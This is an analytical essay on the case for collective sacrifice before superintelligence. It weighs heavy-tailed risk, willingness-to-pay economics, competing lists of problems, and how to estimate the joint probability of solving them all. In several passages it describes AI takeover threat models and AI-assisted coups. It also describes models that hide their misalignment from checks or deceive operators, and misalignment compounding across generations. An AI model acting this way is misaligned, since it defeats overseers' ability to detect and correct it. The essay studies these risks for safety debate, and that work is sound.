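# Problems that must all be solved together, heavy-tailed risk, and the case for collective sacrifice before superintelligence

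## The question and the ideas it rests on

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) adds that the comparison only makes sense for tasks where "better" has a fairly clear meaning and people are not already near the best possible performance, as they are in noughts and crosses. Several companies hope to build superintelligence. People disagree about how much a society should give up to make its arrival go well, and some argue that society should give up a great deal, and soon.

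The question has lately become practical. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, postponed training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people and said its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

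### The argument

In its simplest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A good passage to superintelligence requires society to solve several hard problems, all of them, within the same short period.
2. The outcomes of powerful technology are so uneven that a few extreme cases outweigh all the others.
3. Ordinary caution, which takes problems one at a time and looks mainly at the typical case, is therefore too little.

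Conclusion: society should accept large costs now.

Many people who expect superintelligence would reject the opening claim because they think everything depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. In their view, humanity loses power for good if developers fail at alignment, and aligned systems solve the remaining problems if they succeed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues against this view at length. It starts from the prospect that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Societies would then face new weapons, attempts to seize power with the help of superintelligence, and disputes over the rights of digital beings in quick succession. Some of these problems would arrive before any aligned superintelligence existed to help. Others have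 remedies, such as agreements to share power, that people can only reach beforehand. Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He focuses on how much power a system confers, whether on itself or on its user, so a perfectly obedient system would still be dangerous in the hands of a doomsday cult.

This is good support for "several" but weaker support for "all". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats its challenges as forks in the road that may affect how well the future goes, and a society could presumably take a bad turn at one fork and still do tolerably. The argument depends on the stronger claim that failure on any one problem spoils the whole result. Testing that claim requires listing the problems with their deadlines, estimating the joint success probability (the chance that society solves every problem on the list in time), and asking what solving only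 some of them would be worth.

### Height and wealth

The premise about uneven outcomes rests on an idea from statistics. Suppose ten thousand adults are in a hall and someone a metre taller than their average walks in. The average height rises by a tenth of a millimetre. Now suppose the ten thousand own $100,000 each and the newcomer owns $100 billion. Average wealth rises to about $10 million, and the newcomer holds 99 per cent of the total.

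In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are common enough to dominate totals or averages. Wealth is distributed this way, unlike height, and this makes it harder to learn about from experience. A few hundred people picked at random give a good estimate of average height. But the same sample will probably include no billionaire, in which case its average wealth will be far too low and nothing in the sample will reveal the mistake.

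People who accept the premise think that technology resembles wealth in this respect. Nielsen suggests that the good and bad extremes might grow together because a deeper understanding of nature gives individuals and small groups more power, which can be used to help or to destroy. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who warned in 1955 that the more useful a technique could be, the more its effects could destabilise the world. At the harmful extreme, Nielsen places "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He knows of none today, but he thinks people will probably discover some if science continues under its present institutions. He offers this as an opinion and does not try to prove it. Intuition of this kind cannot establish that technology has a heavy tail, so the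 evidence has to come from the record of past technologies, as far as that record can provide it.

The worst outcomes in the tail are existential catastrophes, which include human extinction and any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people but was not an existential catastrophe, because the world could recover from it. A permanent global dictatorship might be one even if it killed nobody.

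### Expected value and willingness to pay

Expected value is the usual starting point for weighing a small chance of such a loss against the certain sacrifice required to prevent it. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1 per cent chance of killing the roughly eight billion people now alive has an expected toll of 80 million deaths.

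No possible outcome matches that figure. Ninety-nine times in a hundred nobody dies, and whoever took precautions looks foolish afterwards. This is normal for heavy-tailed risks, because most of the expected loss comes from cases that hardly ever occur. It is also the main reason to suspect that ordinary caution is not enough. People learn caution from frequent accidents, such as car crashes and house fires, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to learn from it.

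Willingness to pay is the largest share of its consumption that a society would give up for a stated reduction in risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that US government agencies already place on the life of an average American when they write safety rules, about $10 million. This figure is scaled up from what people would pay to avoid small risks of death, and is not a price at which anyone would sell a life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

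If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. The amount can exceed a year's output because it protects perhaps forty years of remaining life. Even without counting future generations, Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years.

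However, spending $100,000 is justified only if it removes the whole risk. If the available measures would remove only a tenth of it, the same arithmetic justifies $10,000. The claim that ordinary caution is too little therefore depends on whether expected-value reasoning still gives usable answers when the tail is very heavy, and on how large the budget remains after accounting for how effective the spending would be.

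### What extra consumption is worth

Multiplying dollars by probabilities also treats every dollar alike, although an extra thousand matters far more to a poor household than to a rich one. Economists commonly describe the decline with this function:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

Here c is consumption and u(c) is the well-being, or utility, that it brings. The parameter η is relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm, ln c, replaces it. For someone who consumes ten times as much as today, an extra dollar brings a tenth of today's benefit if η = 1 and a hundredth if η = 2.

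That may look like a technicality, but in a gamble on survival it can decide the answer. Take a simple case in which AI either multiplies everyone's consumption for good or kills everyone. The formula compares levels of consumption with one another and does not compare any of them with death, so the example needs one more number. Set today's consumption at 1, let death count as 0, and let a year of life at today's standard be worth 5 years' consumption. (Jones values forty remaining years at about 180 years of consumption, which makes 4.5 for each.) The gamble breaks even when the probability of extinction is

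p = 1 − 5 / (5 + gain),

where the gain from multiplying consumption by m is ln m if η = 1 and 1 − 1/m if η = 2. Any higher risk makes the gamble a bad one.

| Consumption multiplied by | Break-even risk of extinction, η = 1 | Break-even risk of extinction, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 31.5% | 15.3% |
| 100 | 47.9% | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 58.0% | 16.7% |

A large enough fortune justifies any risk short of certain death when η = 1, but when η = 2 the acceptable risk of death never exceeds one in six, because unlimited wealth adds at most 1 unit to a life already worth 5.

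Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, used fuller models to ask when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, and found a similar divide. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), large gains in consumption could justify a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. When η is 2 or more, Jones reports, the acceptable risk is much smaller. But the ceiling applies to gains from consuming more in each year of life and not to gains from living longer. If AI also lowers mortality, relatively large risks can be worth taking even at these higher values of η. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth therefore depends on whether one expects AI mainly to raise consumption or to extend lives.

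### Four kinds of sacrifice

The conclusion calls for large sacrifices of an unspecified kind. A collective sacrifice is a burden that a whole society bears for a shared aim. In this debate, the burden can be money, forgone growth, delay, or exposure to danger.

Money is the simplest sacrifice. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, his modelling supports spending at least 1 per cent of US GDP a year on reducing AI risk, which Stanford GSB (2026) puts at more than $310 billion. Forgone growth is harder to see because it never appears in a budget. During the pandemic, Americans faced a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent and cut back their economic activity, losing nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Jones uses this as a benchmark but concedes that there is little reason to think the amount was right.

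Delaying a technology postpones its benefits as well as its dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that even one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment. He does not want a halt, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

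Exposure to danger is also a sacrifice, although people who call for sacrifice seldom mean this kind. A society that goes ahead with superintelligence for its benefits asks its members to accept some chance of being killed. People who want to slow down are also asking for a sacrifice, and not only of money, because some people could die waiting for cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes.

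That is about 62 million deaths a year. If superintelligence would have prevented all of them, each year of delay would mean 62 million more deaths. The true figure would be lower, since no cure reaches everybody at once and some deaths have causes that medicine cannot prevent. But it is of the same order as the 80 million expected deaths from a 1 per cent risk of extinction. On a bare count of deaths, a year's wait would have to lower that risk by roughly three quarters of a percentage point to prevent as many deaths as it allows. Whether it would do so depends on what people do with the year, which the three premises do not specify.

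Delay does the most harm to the old and the gravely ill, who may not live to see the cures, while going ahead endangers everyone, including children and people in countries with no say in the matter. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because they think that too many people would die during the delay or that nobody has the right to impose the burden. Even if the sacrifice is justified, societies may refuse to make it when the loss it would prevent is uncertain.

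The count also depends on whose interests it includes. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which considers only effects on people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice made, and he leaves the alternative to future work. If people who would otherwise have been born later also count, extinction means the loss of far more than eight billion lives, while the loss from a year's delay stays about the same.

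## Which problems must be solved, and by when

People who say that society must solve several hard problems at once before superintelligence arrives can mean three different things.

Saying that problems must all be solved together can mean that each one is necessary, so failure on one spoils the result however well the rest go. Suppose engineers find a cheap and reliable way to align AI systems, but one leading developer never adopts it. People are then still unprotected from that developer's systems. But the problems don't have to be solved at the same time. The engineers could finish ten years before the last company adopts their method, as long as nobody builds a dangerous system in between.

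Saying that problems must all be solved together can mean that they share a deadline. For example, the United States and China might promise each other that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits, while engineers work on alignment. Neither effort interferes with the other, but both have to finish before superintelligence exists.

Solving one problem can make another harder. A developer that moves fast to keep its lead over a careless rival has less time for safety work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two more examples. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners, but would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Giving digital beings rights might leave them with less reason to take power by force, but could also restrict the techniques developers may use to align them.

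The sacrifice required depends on whether the problems only share a deadline or also conflict. If they only share a deadline, money helps, since separate teams can work in parallel, and a delay gives all of them more time. If they conflict, extra effort on one can undo the effort on another. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes the most general conflict. Fear of misuse is a reason to restrict access to the most capable AI, but fear of concentrated power is a reason to spread it widely. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that either extreme would end well. Even a pause could raise the same conflict, because he thinks very intrusive checks on whether everyone has paused might themselves concentrate power.

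Solving some of these problems would help solve others. A technique for reading an AI system's intentions would make the system easier to align and would also let its developer see when not to release it.

### Four lists

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* groups its "grand challenges" under ten headings: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, the lock-in of values, digital minds, space, new competitive pressures, damage to public reasoning, the capture of abundance, and problems nobody has thought of yet. Some entries include specific examples. A large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. If each copy of a digital being had a vote, most political power would go to the beings that copied themselves fastest.

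A much shorter list has three "pillars": technical alignment, safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination between the organisations able to deploy. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and assumes that an unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone. The pillars can partly replace one another. If society needs 100 points in total, they could be split 33, 33 and 34 or 90, 5 and 5, as long as each pillar contributes at least a little. For example, if the American and Chinese governments both fully understood the danger, they might hold back their unaligned systems for decades, even with no treaty and almost no useful alignment research.

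Another list begins at the point where developers have already solved alignment and prevented common kinds of misuse. Three problems remain:

- **Coordination.** A race could push developers to release systems without applying the alignment solution properly.
- **Power distribution.** Whoever controls AI that outperforms people at most work controls most of the world's productive capacity.
- **Economic transition.** People whose labour nobody needs lose their bargaining power, and they may have about three years to adjust where the industrial revolution took about sixty.

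One critic would divide power distribution into four problems: resolving conflicting interests fairly, keeping AI out of irresponsible hands, giving each party grounds to trust the arrangement, and winning support for it. The number of problems on a list depends partly on how its writer divides them. This complicates any argument that many things must go right, such as the one made by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares.

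Barak lists five families of bad scenarios instead of tasks: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI, concentration of power among a few people, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries, and a catch-all he calls the "hot mess".

| Problem | Grand challenges | Three pillars | List that takes alignment as solved | Barak's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to AI | Yes | Yes | No, by assumption | Yes |
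| New weapons and catastrophic misuse | Yes | No | Mostly outside it, by assumption | Yes |
| Reckless racing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within the hot mess |
| A few people or one country gaining lasting power | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human labour losing its value | Under concentration of power | No | Yes | Under concentration of power |
| Damage to public reasoning | Yes | No | No | Within the hot mess |
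| Lock-in of values | Yes | No | No | No |
| Treatment of digital minds | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ownership of space | Yes | No | No | No |

Much of the difference comes from the outcome each writer had in mind. The three pillars are about survival. A good treaty on the ownership of other star systems is not necessary for survival, since a bad one would kill nobody, but it may well be necessary to prevent any single country from owning nearly everything. Calling a problem necessary is therefore unclear unless the goal is stated. A more ambitious goal requires solving more problems, but falling short of it need not be a catastrophe.

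Barak guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, it will be through a combination of many factors and not one event, so this "hot mess" does not fit on a checklist of problems. He compares it with the First World War, which none of the parties intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his illustration, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. Companies then reserve scarce computing power for their richest clients. Terrorists use AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage, and the US government panics and withholds new models from the public. China starts a secret programme, each side grows to fear the other, and eventually one of them believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

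In Barak's scenario, no problem becomes a catastrophe until the last step. Several partial failures are enough for disaster, whereas strict necessity means that one complete failure is enough. If Barak is right, a society could keep every problem on its list below the level of catastrophe and still end in disaster. But he offers this as a guess, calls the scenario unpredictable by nature, and thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

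### The case that only alignment matters

People who think everything depends on alignment can agree that all of these problems are real and still see no reason to work on most of them now. A treaty on asteroid mining would be useless under a misaligned superintelligence, and an aligned one could write a better treaty. The early work is wasted either way, much as a chemist gains little by searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find far more quickly. On this view, alignment is the only real bottleneck, and working on the other problems takes time away from it.

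OpenAI supports the hopeful half of this argument. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that nearly every human problem looks solvable with a capable enough AGI, because intelligence lies behind most past progress, including literacy and medicine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would call a system aligned if it could carry out some enormous task without killing everyone, even if it did not agree perfectly with human values. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes. He thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that. Someone who expects humanity to fail at this would leave the question of how to divide the wealth for later. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2022) rejects many of Yudkowsky's arguments, but he too thinks that humanity is much more likely to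 be deliberately disempowered by AI systems than to destroy itself with physical technologies.

Defenders of this view can add that coordination and distribution would not need separate solutions. A company that has a working alignment method, and knows that its system would kill its own staff without it, has a strong reason to use the method. An AI that acted in humanity's interests would not let its owners starve everyone else.

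I find a change of meaning in that last sentence's "truly", and critics have noticed it too.

A system that does what its makers intend may work well for them and badly for everyone else. A system that serves the interests of all humanity would avoid this, but if "alignment" means building such a system, it includes deciding whose interests count and how to weigh them. Defining alignment this way shortens the list of problems only by making alignment a larger problem.

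The point about companies is stronger, but it requires each developer to judge its own system and its rivals' systems correctly. In one scenario that illustrates the three pillars, a careful developer has almost finished an aligned AGI when it hears a false rumor that a competitor is about to release one. The developer releases its own system early because it believes that system is the safer of the two, and everyone dies.

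### What can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that aligned superintelligence could solve many problems, and gives a test for deciding which of them can wait until it exists.

A problem cannot wait if it arrives before AI that can manage it. For example, AI that can distort public debate may arrive before anyone can use AI to repair the damage.

Even if a problem arrives late, it may be solvable only early. One reason is that early decisions set precedents. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. The paper predicts major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

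Time lags are another reason some problems may need to be solved before superintelligence arrives. Treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen well beforehand.

The last reason is the veil of ignorance, meaning that people can agree on fair terms while none of them knows who will come out ahead. Suppose the United States and China are racing, and one has an 80 per cent chance of winning everything and the other a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that each values a share s of the world's resources at √s, so that the first tenth matters more to it than the last. (This is the earlier utility function with η = ½, apart from a constant factor.) They could instead agree to split the resources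 80–20:

| | Value of racing | Value of the agreed split |
|---|---|---|
| Likely winner | 0.8 × √1 = 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |
| Likely loser | 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |

Both do better by agreeing. Once the likely winner has won, however, it gets 0.89 by sharing and 1 by not sharing, so it no longer has a selfish reason to share. The same change in incentives threatens an agreement the two countries have already signed, so they also need a way to bind the winner. The paper acknowledges that this is very challenging and expresses hope that AI could help, but such help may come only when the race is nearly over.

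Three problems show how the test works in practice:

- **A coup with the help of AI** fails at the first step. People who want power could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. This is surely easier for a system with willing human helpers than for one acting alone, so the danger probably comes before that of AI takeover. Afterwards nobody could ask superintelligence to restore the balance, because the plotters would control it.
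- **The settlement of other star systems** comes late, but early precedents may shape it and the first to arrive may be hard to dislodge. Governments do not have to decide now who should own the galaxy. They could agree that nobody sends settling probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval, and leave the rest until they have better advice.
- **Nanotechnology**, in the sense of machines that build things atom by atom, can mostly wait. It will probably come late in the period of rapid progress, so the paper sees limited value in preparing now, though it would like a few people to develop expertise.

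The verdict on nanotechnology depends on a forecast about the order in which technologies arrive, and would be wrong if the forecast is wrong. The test also defers only parts of headings, never a whole one, and the paper names eight of the ten headings as containing work that should start early.

So several problems share a deadline, but an opportunity can be worth taking before it disappears without being essential to survival. Someone who believes alignment is the only bottleneck can therefore still hold a weaker view, that other problems also have early deadlines but alignment deserves most of the effort because failure there is more likely or worse.

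### The first critical try

Alignment may have an unusually strict deadline. In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is unaligned. They could not learn from a failure, as engineers usually do, because nobody would survive it.

Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems can provide a lot of information beforehand, but he worries that the lessons will not carry over to stronger ones. Some problems may appear only when a system is capable enough to deceive its operators or has an opportunity to overpower them. He also sees a time limit, because he expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If the leading developers all hold back, they only postpone that limit, unless hardware and software progress both stop everywhere.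 He thinks that having only one try, or having a time limit, would be enough by itself to make the challenge a threat to humanity.

Developers would also have to get many key things right on that try, without anyone to tell them which things those are. So on Yudkowsky's account, alignment is itself a set of problems that must all be solved together.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) points out that critical tries are common and usually harmless. A sip from a new bottle of water is one, because the drinker would get no second chance if it contained deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People have also succeeded at very difficult things the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising under conditions close enough to the real ones. It is almost true by definition that the first critical try must succeed, so the dispute is over whether developers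 can learn enough from safe practice beforehand.

Carlsmith defines the critical moment as the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four versions of it:

| Which systems could disempower humanity | Prospects of never reaching that point |
|---|---|
| One system, acting alone | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each system |
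| Several systems that coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to defend against others |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | Harder still, because preventing communication between them is not enough |
| Several systems acting separately over a long time | Better than for a short time, because people can notice and correct each attempt |

He thinks society should try to ensure that no single system can ever take over. This would require widely distributed power and strong defences, so safety would depend less on alignment and more on solving other problems on the lists.

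The main reply to Yudkowsky is that gradual deployment gives developers many tries. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden leap. It now regards AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and says that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It attributes its caution over GPT-2, an early language model that it initially withheld, to the older view. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at the company, disputed this account, saying that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, caution was compatible with learning from deployment even then.

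Christiano accepts that the critical try must succeed but thinks people can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increases, with no drastic jump from safe to dangerous. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. But he also thinks companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and affects the scientific one less.

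A proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes how developers could make repeated attempts to align a single model. They would look for signs of misalignment, roughly identify the cause, rewind the last stages of training as far as necessary, and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans. They would continue to monitor the model after release.

All of this depends on detecting misalignment. If a model hides its misalignment, it passes the checks, and the developers don't try again because they think they have succeeded. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that OpenAI's plan rests on unproven assumptions, which OpenAI should take responsibility for proving. OpenAI says that it has not yet proved that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, and that lessons from earlier models are useful but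 not definitive.

More tries can also make matters worse if each system helps to build the next. Barak expects misalignment to either grow or shrink over such a process, since it would take a remarkable coincidence for it to stay level. If each generation had 10 per cent less misalignment than the one before, 12 per cent of the original amount would remain after twenty generations. If each had 10 per cent more, there would be nearly seven times the original amount. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink, but says that this remains to be seen.

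Gradual deployment helps less with several of the other problems. Developers learn about their models from it, but it does not undo a successful coup or give rival countries another chance to bargain as equals once one of them has won. Carlsmith notes that people will not necessarily know when the first critical try is happening, so anyone who wants these safeguards in place by then has to prepare them without knowing the date.

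## How likely it is that every problem is solved

Suppose that society must solve five problems to come through the arrival of superintelligence safely, and that it has an 80 per cent chance of solving each one in time. Both numbers are invented. If the problems have nothing to do with one another, the joint success probability is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

Even if society would probably solve any given problem on the list, multiplying the probabilities suggests that it would probably not solve all of them. The argument that many things must go right is persuasive mostly because of this calculation. But the calculation assumes independence, which means that solving one problem makes society neither more nor less likely to solve the others. Without that assumption, the probability of solving them all could be anything from 0 to 80 per cent.

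Across 100 equally likely futures, each of the five problems would go unsolved in 20. If those are the same 20 futures for all five problems, society solves everything in the other 80, so the joint probability is 80 per cent. It can't be higher, because society can't solve all five problems in more futures than it solves any one of them. If the five sets of 20 never overlap, they fill all 100 futures. Society then solves exactly four problems in every future, so the joint probability is zero.

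The same reasoning works for a list of any length. If p₁, …, pₙ are the chances of solving the separate problems, then

max(0, 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]) ≤ P(all solved) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

These limits are close together only when society is nearly certain to solve each problem. If each of five problems has a 95 per cent chance of being solved, the chance that all five are solved is between 75 and 95 per cent, however the problems are connected. At 80 per cent each, it could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent, depending on the connections.

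The joint probability would be zero only if solving four problems guaranteed failure at the fifth, which would be strange. Milder conflicts are realistic and can push the probability below 33 per cent. For example, a merger of AI projects might reduce racing but make a coup easier. The probability rises above 33 per cent when whatever helps with one problem also helps with the others.

### A common cause

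A common cause is a factor, such as institutional competence, that raises or lowers the chance of solving several problems at once. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the world is competent, in which case it has a 95 per cent chance of solving each problem. Otherwise it is incompetent and has a 20 per cent chance with each. Within either kind of world the problems are independent. Taken singly, each problem is exactly as hard as before:

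0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 80%.

But the chance of solving all five is now

0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.20⁵ ≈ 62%.

Almost all of this comes from the competent world, since an incompetent one would solve all five only about three times in 10,000.

The figure is higher because each success is evidence that society is competent. Once society has solved one problem, the probability that it is competent rises from 80 to 95 per cent, so it is more likely to solve the next.

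| Problem | Chance of solving it, if independent | Chance of solving it after solving all the earlier ones, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% |
| All five | 33% | 62% |

If the outcomes share a common cause, the chance of solving every problem also depends less on how many problems are listed, and so less on how a writer divides them up. With ten problems of the same kind, the chance of solving them all is 11 per cent if the outcomes are independent and 48 per cent if they share the common cause.

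A developer's success at repairing failures after they occur is weak evidence that it would succeed on a first critical try.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and multiplied. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that Trump would pass the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 per cent.

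This is the leading example in *multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a mistake that Yudkowsky named. Someone commits the fallacy by listing many stages on the way to an outcome, guessing a probability for each, and multiplying the guesses into a misleadingly small number. Several errors can contribute:

- **Forgetting what the earlier successes would show.** The probability for each stage should assume that all the previous ones went well. A Trump who had won the early contests was a stronger candidate than the one Silver was judging in August. Early success can also help to cause later success. By January, according to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favour him.
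- **Treating an optional stage as a necessary one.** Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one.
- **Avoiding extreme numbers.** A forecaster who never goes above 80 per cent for a stage will reach 11 per cent after ten stages and about 1 per cent after twenty, whatever the subject.

None of this makes multiplication wrong. For any events A, B and C,

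P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This is a theorem, and the right-hand column of the table above is consistent with it. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends careful use of the method. Yudkowsky had attacked his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional, so his chance of the cryonics company failing, for example, assumed that society had not collapsed first. He also points out that people routinely estimate sales by estimating what share of potential customers will continue from each step to the next, and that this works much better than guessing the total.

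A business can count how many of the customers who reached the fourth step of a sale went on to the fifth, but nobody has a comparable record of civilisations that solved four of the problems of superintelligence. Kaufman concedes that it is really hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would imply, and gives this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

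The fallacy can mislead optimists. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk from misaligned AI when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, sets out the estimate and criticises it at length. It consists of five things that could save humanity:

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if nothing above it has |
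|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the systems down | 60% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6 per cent. The blogger calls this an insane level of risk and wants the world to do much more about it. But he adds that even someone who gave each step towards doom an 80 per cent chance should put doom at only about one in three. This is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent again, but now as the probability of catastrophe instead of success.

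The blogger knows about the fallacy and says he avoided it by making each figure conditional on the earlier hopes having failed. Harms doubts that he adjusted them enough. The doubt is fair, because whatever stopped ordinary training from aligning an AI might well stop better methods too. Lowering the chance for better methods to 50 per cent and the chance of a shutdown to 40 per cent would raise the total to 6.5 per cent. Harms also objects that the list omits other routes to disaster, such as a gradual loss of human influence, although the blogger does give deliberate misuse a separate 8 per cent.

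Pessimists can make the same mistake by dividing survival into stages. Harms offers a parody: humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. A seemingly reasonable guess of a 99 per cent chance of survival each year gives a 63 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. But the guess for 2093 ignores everything that people would have learned by surviving until then.

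Adding probabilities can also inflate a risk. TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, points out that slightly exaggerated probabilities for many separate routes to an outcome will add up to a very large total. TFD rarely sees anyone do this sum explicitly. More often, people just say that the case is "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave readers to imagine the total. In the five-problem example, adding the five 20 per cent chances of failure gives 100 per cent, which is right only if no two failures can happen together. With the common cause, failures often happen together, and the chance of at least one is 38 per cent.

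### Two arguments that run in opposite directions

Soares thinks there is more than a 90 per cent chance that misaligned AI ruins humanity within the lifetimes of people alive today. He argues that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and sorts them into three groups.

The state of the world has to allow somebody to use AI safely. For example, at least one leading organisation needs enough time to build an aligned system, so it must either be years ahead of the others or have rivals who are careful not to hurry it. Researchers have to solve the technical problem, noticing every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. The organisation itself also has to work well enough to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and to avoid leaking its methods to less careful people.

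In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides catastrophe into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. He considers AI systems that can make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
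| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

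The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent the following year. He calls the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

Soares's argument treats survival as the outcome that needs many things to happen, while Carlsmith's treats catastrophe that way. Both are consistent with the rules of probability. If all the conditions on Soares's list are necessary, the chance of survival cannot exceed the chance that they all hold. If Carlsmith's six steps together amount to a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance that all six happen. The two estimates are also logically consistent, since the chance of catastrophe can be both at least 5 per cent and at least 90 per cent.

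They conflict only if each is read as an estimate of the total risk. Carlsmith says his product is a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, and he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for those cases. He thinks the steps capture his main uncertainties, and he would be far less worried if he learned that one of them was false. Soares grants that not every item on his list is strictly necessary, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

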